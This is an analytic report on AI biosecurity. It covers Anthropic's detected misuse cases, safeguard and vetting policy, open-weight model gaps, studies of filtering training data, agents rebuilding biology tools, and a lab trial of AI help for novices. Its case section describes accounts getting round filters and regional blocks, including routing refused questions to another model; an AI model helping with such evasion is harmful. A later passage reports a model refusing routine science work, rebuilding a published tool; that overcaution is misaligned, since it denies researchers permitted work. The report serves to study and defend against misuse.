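| Chikungunya virus | Later edited research write-ups | Blocked the original requests |
| Bird flu in mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
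| Animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and design software | Largely let the work through |
| Toxins and a viral protein | Helped with redesign and progress reports | Largely let the work through |

Anthropic discovered the chikungunya case in May 2026, when the filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and joint pain that can last for months. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. Anthropic explains less about how it found the other four cases, though it linked one account to a network it had already banned.

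Anthropic banned the accounts it found in all five cases and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the chikungunya case, it also alerted other AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator regained access within days, and the research continued. The operator had also arranged for a competitor's model to receive any questions Claude refused. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic did not name that model or say whether it answered.

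The bird flu case is better evidence for filters. Over several weeks the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks this was because of the filters on its stronger models, which fits the BioTIER results, where Sonnet 4 refused far fewer risky questions than Opus 4. Anthropic estimates that the help Claude gave was mainly clerical. A filter on the best model can therefore reduce the quality of the help people get, even if it does not stop them. This works only as long as the lightly guarded models are too weak to give significant help.

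In the two toxin cases, the filter let most of the work through by design. Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were specialists studying new compounds that might become medicines. The company banned them for using Claude from countries it does not serve, so they might still be using it if they lived in a country it does serve.

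### Weapons programmes or ordinary science?

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The company was worried by the combination of dangerous subjects, links to states and attempts at concealment. One researcher, for instance, told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in reports to a national research programme.

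The company also argues that a lack of obvious malice proves little. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research. The warning is fair, but it makes the cases harder to interpret, because ordinary-looking work is no evidence either way if a weapons programme can look exactly like ordinary science.

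Outside experts were cautious. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that all the pathogens were current public health threats, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. Military institutes, including American ones, study infectious diseases to protect their own troops. He said nobody could tell from the report whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know about the researchers' publications, their funding and whether the country had such a programme. The researchers might have hidden to conceal weapons work, or only because they wanted the best tools for their careers. A second expert, who asked to remain anonymous, also thought they could have been legitimate researchers getting round a regional block.

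One of Anthropic's findings supports the more innocent explanation. The company searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. If ordinary scientists in blocked countries routinely hide where they are, doing so is weak evidence that someone is building a weapon.

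### Missiles and hacking

Intent was much clearer in some of the other misuse Anthropic reported. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on three weapons programmes, including one for a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km. The safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

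Hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole the email of at least two companies that make drone parts. Anthropic stopped these operations on its service, but only after they had done damage. Reviewing accounts after the fact gives weaker protection if misuse takes hours than if it takes weeks or months, as OpenAI expects in biology.

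Another case shows why reviewers need to look at whole accounts. A buyer in Moscow used Claude to find goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Each request for a price or a supplier looked mundane, so a filter that checked them one at a time would have been unlikely to flag them.

### The cases nobody counted

These cases show that monitoring catches some misuse, but not how much it misses. Five detected biology projects would imply about ten in total if monitoring catches half of them, and about a hundred if it catches one in twenty. Anthropic also chose the cases as illustrations, so five is not a count of all the projects it detected.

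A developer could estimate the share of misuse it catches by having testers pose as misusers without telling the reviewers. Something like this happened by accident when Anthropic's nuclear classifier flagged some of the company's own testers. Published results from planned exercises would be more informative than more case studies.

Anthropic found no biological misuse of its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos. This may mean that their stricter filters work, but the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 was public for less than three months of that period, with its availability interrupted. Outsiders cannot check the company's account of any of the five biology cases because the names are secret.

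The record also covers only closed models. As these become stricter, more of the people who warrant monitoring may move to models that nobody monitors. A fall in detected cases could then mean either that misuse has declined or that more of it goes undetected.

### Why developers added safeguards in 2025

Three of the largest developers strengthened their biological safeguards within about three months of each other. Anthropic was first, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with new protections aimed at a narrow set of tasks in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution, taken because the model's test results had improved. Unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, though it had not established that it was.

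OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT Agent. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards it had planned for a model that could. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for such weapons, and it added precautions while studying the model further.

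The three companies define the danger differently, but all were worried about people with limited skills or resources. Their decisions are evidence that the test results no longer reassured them, but do not show that the models gave real help. A model can do well enough on a test of expert knowledge to cause concern long before a novice could use it to succeed in a laboratory.

By 2026 Anthropic was also worried about misuse by experts. Its tests had clearly placed the 2025 models Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It could not say the same of its newest models. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A filter against experts does far more harm to legitimate work than one against novices, because it has to cover much of ordinary research instead of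 concentrating on known weapons.

### Vetted access and blocked scientists

Anthropic diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers once they learned of this. The company was promoting Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery while diverting questions about biology and chemistry.

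The August revision helped patients, students and doctors more than it helped laboratories. Anthropic said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. In the same month, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented results from its Mythos and Opus models. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* reports that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Anthropic was therefore advertising a use of its strongest models that most biologists could not try.

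Switching between models also means that two parts of the same analysis may come from different models. IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy, advises researchers to record which model gave each answer and when a switch occurred, and to repeat any important analysis. This extra work falls on people whose questions the filter should usually have allowed.

Anthropic replied that it had known the filter would frustrate legitimate users. It said it had started with a broad one because the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months, and because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It then rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts inside and outside the company. The large improvement in August suggests that the critics were right about many of the blocked questions, but Anthropic may not have been able to draw the line as well in June.

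Anthropic now offers the Life Sciences Verification Program for the research it still blocks. Life scientists who pass its checks can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the newest Mythos model is available to vetted organisations through such verification programmes. OpenAI had announced a similar scheme with GPT-5 in August 2025, offering a less restricted version to trusted customers in biodefence and the life sciences.

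Invitations are scarce, however. By comparison, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for researchers around the world, with more to follow. A virologist with one of these subscriptions still needs separate approval for the blocked work.

Supporters of vetting see it as the least bad option. Steph Guerra, lead author of a report from the RAND Corporation, told Axios that she wants large new projects to produce the biological data needed to cure diseases, with tiers of access so that only legitimate scientists can use the most easily misused data. She accepts that biology has benefited from being open. The five cases show how hard it is to decide who counts as legitimate. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context, so a check on employment alone might have given that person access.

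Anthropic nevertheless concludes that trusted user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. The cases support part of this, since a developer that knows who its users are can at least ask questions and hold someone responsible. But a programme that turns away most of the world's biologists also gives some of them a reason to use the kind of platform Anthropic found in May.

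### What the law requires

The European Union imposes the broadest legal duties. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, including by trying to defeat their safeguards, and must assess and reduce any very large-scale risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and publishing the weights does not exempt it. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. A voluntary code of practice lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks to assess.

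California's law on frontier AI, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with such weapons. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

Neither the EU nor California requires a particular filter, and both define the incidents developers must report mainly by the harm they cause. No one is known to have been harmed in the five biology cases, so Anthropic probably had no duty to report them. Gounder writes that no American law required the company to build the filter that caught the chikungunya request or to publish what it found. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for doing both but was troubled that they were voluntary.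 He noted that no US government policy requires developers to check their models for biological risks large enough to threaten national security.

US Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, told Common Dreams that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". That slightly overstates the situation in California, where a developer that promises a filter in its published plan can face a penalty for not running it. But the developer writes the plan, so it can reduce its obligations by promising less.

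## Models and biology tools that anyone can download or rebuild

Most safeguards no longer apply once a model runs on other people's computers, so how long restrictions on closed models can delay misuse depends on how soon an open-weight model becomes as capable. Biologists also use specialised AI tools, which mostly come from universities and seldom have any safeguards.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

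The most direct measurements concern hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives open-weight and closed models the same tests and measures how long after a closed model's release a new open-weight model matches it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap in 2026 at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

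The estimate of four months comes from 70 short tasks, some that a data analyst could do and some that require more than ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The estimate of seven months comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was then seven months old. AISI puts less weight on the simulations because it has only a few, and they lack the active defenders a real attacker might face.

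The open-weight models were also cheaper, and their safeguards barely hindered the testers. A full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Measuring the gap between open-weight and closed models in months can be misleading, because closed models improve unevenly. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart later jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found that it still trailed the leading American closed models.

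Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for biology, and AISI cautions against applying its hacking results to other abilities. The available substitutes are estimates of the gap for AI in general. SecureBio puts it at about four months, and in December 2025 AISI used other groups' data to put it at four to eight months. The gap in biology could be wider or narrower, depending on what each developer trains its models to do and what it leaves out of their training data.

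Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the range of four to eight months applied to biology, an equally capable open-weight model would arrive between October 2026 and February 2027. It would probably also refuse fewer requests, since every open-weight model in the BioTIER tests refused fewer than half of the risky questions.

### Leaving knowledge out of a language model

A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can still control what the model learns by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this filtering works and how long its effects last when other people can alter the model.

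Their filter first searched each document for words on a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 papers on sensitive biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these words to need further checking and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then sorted the rest, separating documents that contained risky knowledge from ordinary biology that used the same vocabulary. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

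The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models had the same design but different training data. One was trained on all the data, unfiltered. For the most strictly filtered model, the team removed every document that the word list had flagged, about 8% of the main training data, without using a classifier to identify harmless documents and keep them. For another model, the team used the classifier in the last phase of training, which cut the share of documents removed in that phase from about 9% to 5%.

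O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score well on such questions without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

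The team saw no loss of ability outside biology. The effect within biology is less clear, because the team's questions on harmless biology left out virology and medical genetics, which overlapped too much with the sensitive material. A model without knowledge of that material would probably be a poor assistant to a virologist.

The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas protections added after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated text, as a company might do to adapt a model to its own documents, did not restore the knowledge either.

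This protection is modest in absolute terms. The models had learned from 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as much text as the team used to attack them. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to retrain a model could probably do so for longer than they did, but they expect good data to be harder to get. The question set and its accompanying papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, according to their makers, and those were harmless stand-ins for dangerous material.

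A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, each hard for a non-expert to answer alone but easy with the abstract. The filtered models did well once they had the abstract, so a model that can search the web may be able to use knowledge it never learned. The researchers point out that a person could run the same search without the model. That is only partly reassuring, because much of the help a model gives a novice comes from explaining papers that the novice could find but not understand.

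Another safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes dangerous material, made the filtered models less able to use the abstracts. No combination of defences the team tried withstood every attack. In a closed model, the ability to use supplied information could even be useful, because the provider could connect the filtered model to a database of sensitive knowledge for vetted users only.

The team also tried teaching its models false biology, using an AI model to rewrite the sensitive papers with errors. This barely improved on filtering alone and sometimes raised the models' scores on the sensitive questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that exposure to the vocabulary helped the models guess.

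These models were small and weaker than other open-weight models of their size. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a leading model, which is better at inference, could work out the missing information from the rest of its training data.

### Specialised biology tools and their missing safeguards

Many of the AI tools biologists use learn mainly from molecules instead of ordinary text. One tool might propose a protein that folds into a chosen shape, and another might predict whether a drug will stick to its target. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, explains that specialists used to expect chatbots to raise the floor, by helping novices do what experts already could, and biology tools to raise the ceiling, by helping experts design something worse.

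That division is weakening because chatbots can now operate the tools. Lee, Worland and colleagues (*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, 2026) found that AI agents could manage the first steps of using these tools, which could reduce the expertise a user needs.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* catalogued 1,196 models released since September 2024, including general chatbots with relevant abilities. Only 3.2% had a documented safeguard of any kind, and 2.5% had a documented risk assessment. The leading chatbots accounted for over half of the models with safeguards, and 95% of these chatbots had them, compared with 1.4% of the other biological models.

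About 58% of the models come with the code needed to run them, 46% with their training data and 23% with their weights. Only 3.8% are available solely through the developer's server, where somebody could monitor their use. Steph Guerra of the RAND Corporation told Axios that drug and biotechnology companies already keep many of their tools and data private, so she worries more about the open ones from universities and research institutes.

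The 3.2% figure overstates the problem, because most of these tools probably need no safeguard. Nearly half design proteins or small molecules, mostly for medicine and basic research, and far fewer predict the properties of pathogens. Epoch AI also counted only safeguards that developers had documented. The low rate of risk assessment is more troubling, because a developer who has not considered the risk cannot know whether a tool needs a safeguard.

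### Leaving viruses out of a protein model

Some biology tools use training-data filtering as a safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a large open-weight model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Until recently, nobody had systematically measured how such filtering works as the tools grow.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained new versions of ESM-2, a widely used model that learns by filling in hidden parts of protein sequences. They trained five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and their broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

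Filtering viral proteins out of the training data limited models' ability to predict the effects of mutations in those proteins, with little effect on other proteins, and it worked better in larger models. One test had models rank the effects of mutations and compared their rankings with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered version's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The filtered version's score rose by only 0.071, or 36% as much. On all other proteins, the filtered version improved 99% as much as the unfiltered one. The 36% figure is rough, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%, but the contrast with other proteins is clear.

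This is one of the few results in which a safeguard becomes more effective as the model grows. Extra size improved the unfiltered model's performance on viral proteins but did less for the filtered model, which had little viral data to learn from.

A narrow filter that removed proteins from human-infecting viruses discarded only about one in 900 of the second-largest model's training entries. On the basic task of filling in hidden parts of viral proteins, it still had nearly two-thirds of the effect of the broadest filter, which discarded about one in 21. A developer who wants to limit interference with other research could therefore get much of the benefit by removing little data.

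However, further training restored the lost ability. This took modest resources, though larger models required more. AISI, whose staff took part in the study, describes the filtering as effective and selective "but not necessarily durable".

Both this study and *Deep Ignorance* suggest that undoing a filter takes too little computing to be much of a barrier, so a filter's durability depends largely on how hard the missing data are to find. O'Brien and colleagues had some reason to hope that dangerous text would be scarce. For protein models, Maiwald and colleagues point out that most of the relevant data is already public. They find it more encouraging that the models became good at a virus family's proteins only after training on data from that family. This result supports the proposals to restrict the most sensitive new data at source.

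The averages hide large differences between viruses. Most of the measured loss came from the retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered model was strongest, while some other families showed hardly any change. Maiwald and colleagues trained each version only once and used a single model design. They measured how well the models handled viral proteins, not how much harm a person could do with the models.

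A related technique confines sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model during training. This might suit a developer who wants to remove that part from the public version but keep it in another version for vetted users.

### Managed access to biology tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit better known as NTI, published a plan for vetting users in January 2026. It drew on case studies, interviews with developers and biosecurity specialists, and a workshop. The plan sorts tools into four levels of risk and treats downloading a tool differently from using it on somebody else's server:

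| Risk level of the tool | Who may download all of it | Who may use it on the host's server |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Identified, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identified, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

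The checks become stricter with each level. For a download at level 2, the host might confirm an institutional email address. At level 3 it might also check an identity document and look for publications or other signs that the person works in science. At level 4 it would ask for evidence of the project, such as a grant or a colleague who can vouch for it. A tool that predicts whether two proteins will interact belongs at level 1, while one trained on dangerous pathogens, with new laboratory measurements to confirm its predictions, belongs at level 4.

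Hosting a tool on a website can widen access as well as restrict it, because many biologists lack the computers or programming skills to run a downloaded copy. The host can also watch for unusual patterns of use and investigate them. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Anyone can use a version on the company's server, but only users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights.

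Building software safeguards into the tools themselves looks less promising, since *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found them ineffective against today's AI agents.

The plan's most obvious difficulty is money. A university group that writes a tool for one paper rarely has funds to keep a server running, or staff to examine applications years later. NTI wants funders to pay for shared platforms, which would spread the cost, but some foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government. One person NTI interviewed said researchers might hesitate to identify themselves in case their interests made them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

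Scientific customs also make it harder to restrict access. Most journals and many funders expect researchers to make their data and tools public, and developers who wanted to withhold something have had to negotiate. NTI recommends flexible criteria so that vetting doesn't shut out scientists without an established institution behind them, and one of its interviewees wanted people to make the decisions instead of an automated system. Both measures would make vetting fairer but more expensive.

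The plan can work only if users cannot easily make the tool themselves. NTI acknowledges that if a developer publishes both the code and the training data, a competent user with enough computing power can produce an equivalent model. It suggests that the developer could release the code and restrict the data, or restrict the weights. But a published paper also describes how the tool works, and AI agents have become good at turning such descriptions into software.

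### Rebuilding a tool from its description

In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested how much protection a developer gets from withholding the code. The team, from AISI and SecureBio, asked four AI coding agents to build and train working versions of three published biology tools. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor, suitable training data and no internet access. It received either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool, and could design its version however it liked.

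The simplest of the three tools designs drug-like molecules, and its developer has never released the code. The researchers withhold its name for commercial reasons. ProteinMPNN, the second most complex, proposes protein sequences that should fold into a given shape. RFdiffusion3, the most complex, generates new protein structures. Both protein tools are public, so the team could compare the copies directly with the originals.

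The researchers tested each copy on one function and expressed its score as a percentage of the original's. The table gives the average of three attempts by agents that had the full paper. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T are open-weight models.

| Agent | Unnamed molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6%, by copying known structures |
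| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

Every agent matched the unnamed tool, and the best agent beat ProteinMPNN. An average attempt cost about $13 for the molecule tool, $19 for ProteinMPNN and $31 for RFdiffusion3, including agent fees and computing. Muthupandiyan and colleagues contrast this with the public reconstruction of AlphaFold 2, an earlier version of DeepMind's tool, which took dozens of academics.

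No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol got a high score by returning known protein structures, although the task was to train a model that generates new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% in its best attempt, but almost all its proteins lacked one of the two main structural elements found in natural proteins. The time limit may partly explain the failures, since the original RFdiffusion3 code scored zero when the researchers ran it for the same 12 hours on the same hardware.

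Publishing less of the paper would not have helped much. For ProteinMPNN, agents averaged 84.5% with only the abstract and 92.2% with the whole paper. For the unnamed tool, the abstract was enough. Shortening the methods section to protect a tool may therefore hinder other scientists more than it hinders coding agents.

The agents may have remembered some of what they seemed to work out. An AI judge found clear signs of this in 7 of the 72 attempts and possible signs in 17 more. Most of the flagged attempts involved ProteinMPNN, which has been public since 2022. The judge flagged only 3 of the 24 attempts at the unnamed tool, so memory is a less likely explanation there.

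But the result for the unnamed tool is weaker than its score of 100% suggests. The researchers measured how often it produced chemically valid molecules, which is necessary for a useful drug but far from sufficient. The original developers also had no reason to maximise that one number, whereas the agents did. For the same reason, Claude Opus 5's score of 109.5% on ProteinMPNN doesn't mean that it built a better tool overall. Three tools are also too few to show where the limit lies.

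The biggest help the agents received was the training data, which the team supplied so that differences in data would not distort the comparison. This is sensible in an experiment, but it means ReproBAIT tests what happens when the data is available but the code is secret.

### What withholding a tool can still achieve

Righetti and colleagues compare the cost of training AlphaFold 2 with the cost of the data it learned from. They estimate that training cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of measured protein structures that cost about $12 billion and took scientists decades to assemble. Software was not much of a barrier even before AI agents improved. Three graduate students at MIT built Boltz-1, which is as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months.

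Withholding the code or weights is therefore likely to fail when the data is public and the tool is fairly simple. It is more likely to work when the tool depends on measurements that only its developer has, because a rival would have to repeat the laboratory work. Expensive new data is this field's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, though it is far easier to copy once leaked. NTI's plan treats new experimental data as a reason to give a tool a higher risk level, which fits this reasoning well.

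The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argues that withholding large amounts of data from AI training would be impractical and more likely to hinder research. A restriction would have to be narrow, and nobody knows whether a narrow one would cover enough. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck, but they accept that some harmful abilities might need little of it and that AI agents could gather useful data scattered through the appendices of published papers. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that agents could weaken controls that rely on restricting individual tools or datasets.

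Vetting users is still worthwhile for the riskiest tools, because anyone the host turns away has to spend time and money on a substitute that may not work. The failed copies of RFdiffusion3 show how hard it can be to tell whether a substitute works. One scored 60% but made a very odd range of proteins, and another scored nearly 100% but had copied its answers. A user who looked only at the scores would have missed both problems. An expert would probably notice them, so withholding a tool should delay novices longer than specialists.

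How long keeping a tool's code secret delays anyone also depends on coding agents' safeguards. Muthupandiyan and colleagues tried to include Claude Fable 5 in their study, but it refused the work, even though rebuilding a published tool is a normal part of science. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T did not refuse, and both matched the unnamed tool whose developer had kept its code secret.

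## Trials of how much AI help changes what people can do

Withholding an answer or a tool makes people safer only if it would have changed what an attacker could do. At best, a filter leaves the attacker with search engines, textbooks and videos. Suppose AI multiplies someone's chance of success by r compared with those other resources. A filter that blocked every dangerous request could then prevent at most this share of the successes by people who would have used the model:

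1 − 1/r

If AI doubles the chance of success, a perfect filter prevents half of the successes that would occur with AI. If AI quadruples the chance, the filter prevents three-quarters of them, and if AI makes no difference, it prevents none. The formula leaves out people who would try only because they had AI, so it may understate how many successes a filter prevents. Estimating r requires an experiment in which some people have AI and others do not.

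### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' classifiers were off, so the trial measured what AI adds without them.

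The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a statement of what to achieve, but no instructions on how to do it. The staff who scored the results did not know which group each sample came from. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for the five tasks:

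| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks, which together serve as a proxy for building a virus. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

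AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at this task, compared with 62.5% of the others, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues tested several tasks and counted participants in two ways, so one such result could have arisen by chance. But the AI group also finished this task about six days sooner on average, and more of its members got past each of 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked across four of the tasks.

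### What the interval rules out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the main comparison could show little. For this reason, after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals share an upper end by coincidence.) A 95% credible interval means that, if the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies inside it.

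The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial neither showed an overall effect nor ruled one out. The same statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helped. The interval includes both a doubling of the success rate and a fall of about a quarter, but a fivefold or tenfold improvement is very unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models on tasks like these. By the formula above, a perfect filter would have prevented about 30% of successes at the central estimate and 62% at the top of the interval, while at the bottom, where AI made people less likely to succeed, it would have led to more successes.

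The trial could easily have missed a useful amount of help from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

An average can also hide the few able people who matter most as potential attackers. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, only 2% or 3% of each group would have managed both. Between 5% and 7% managed all three core tasks, so success was concentrated in a few able people. It is important to know whether AI helps such people more than it helps the average novice, but nine successes are too few to tell.

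Other features of the trial limit what can be concluded from it about a real attack. The team supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to join the steps into one continuous project, so the tasks were easier than a real attack would be. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, or more practice with AI. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

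Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone do a delicate task may teach it better than reading about it, which would fit the history of tacit knowledge in weapons programmes. Novices can therefore get some of their help from a source that AI developers' filters don't cover.

### What the forecasters expected

The result surprised most specialists. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were least accurate, predicting 30% without AI and 40% with it. Superforecasters came closest but still expected AI to double the success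 rate, from 8% to 16%.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median estimate rose to 0.7% when they imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, so they expected a fivefold gain in laboratory skill to have a much smaller effect on the chance of an outbreak. That seems reasonable, since an attacker also needs materials, money and a motive, and accidents in professional laboratories don't depend on novices.

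### When the advice was wrong

Some people took the trial as confirmation that laboratory work depends on skills that text cannot convey, while others thought the models had not been good enough. The second explanation gained support in November 2026, when researchers from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation used participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to reconstruct what they had done. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrated on the DNA task, which began with planning that participants could do entirely on a computer.

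According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for this task had asked for the right ones. Only 12 then succeeded, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for wrong materials along with the right ones, and had then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 of the 60 had a plan that could have worked:

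| Participants with AI, at the DNA task | Number |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

As many as 41% of the people with a workable plan succeeded. The 31 others did not have a workable plan, so they could not have succeeded however skilfully they carried it out. The transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. The newer models also cope better with badly worded questions, which helps beginners who do not know the right terms.

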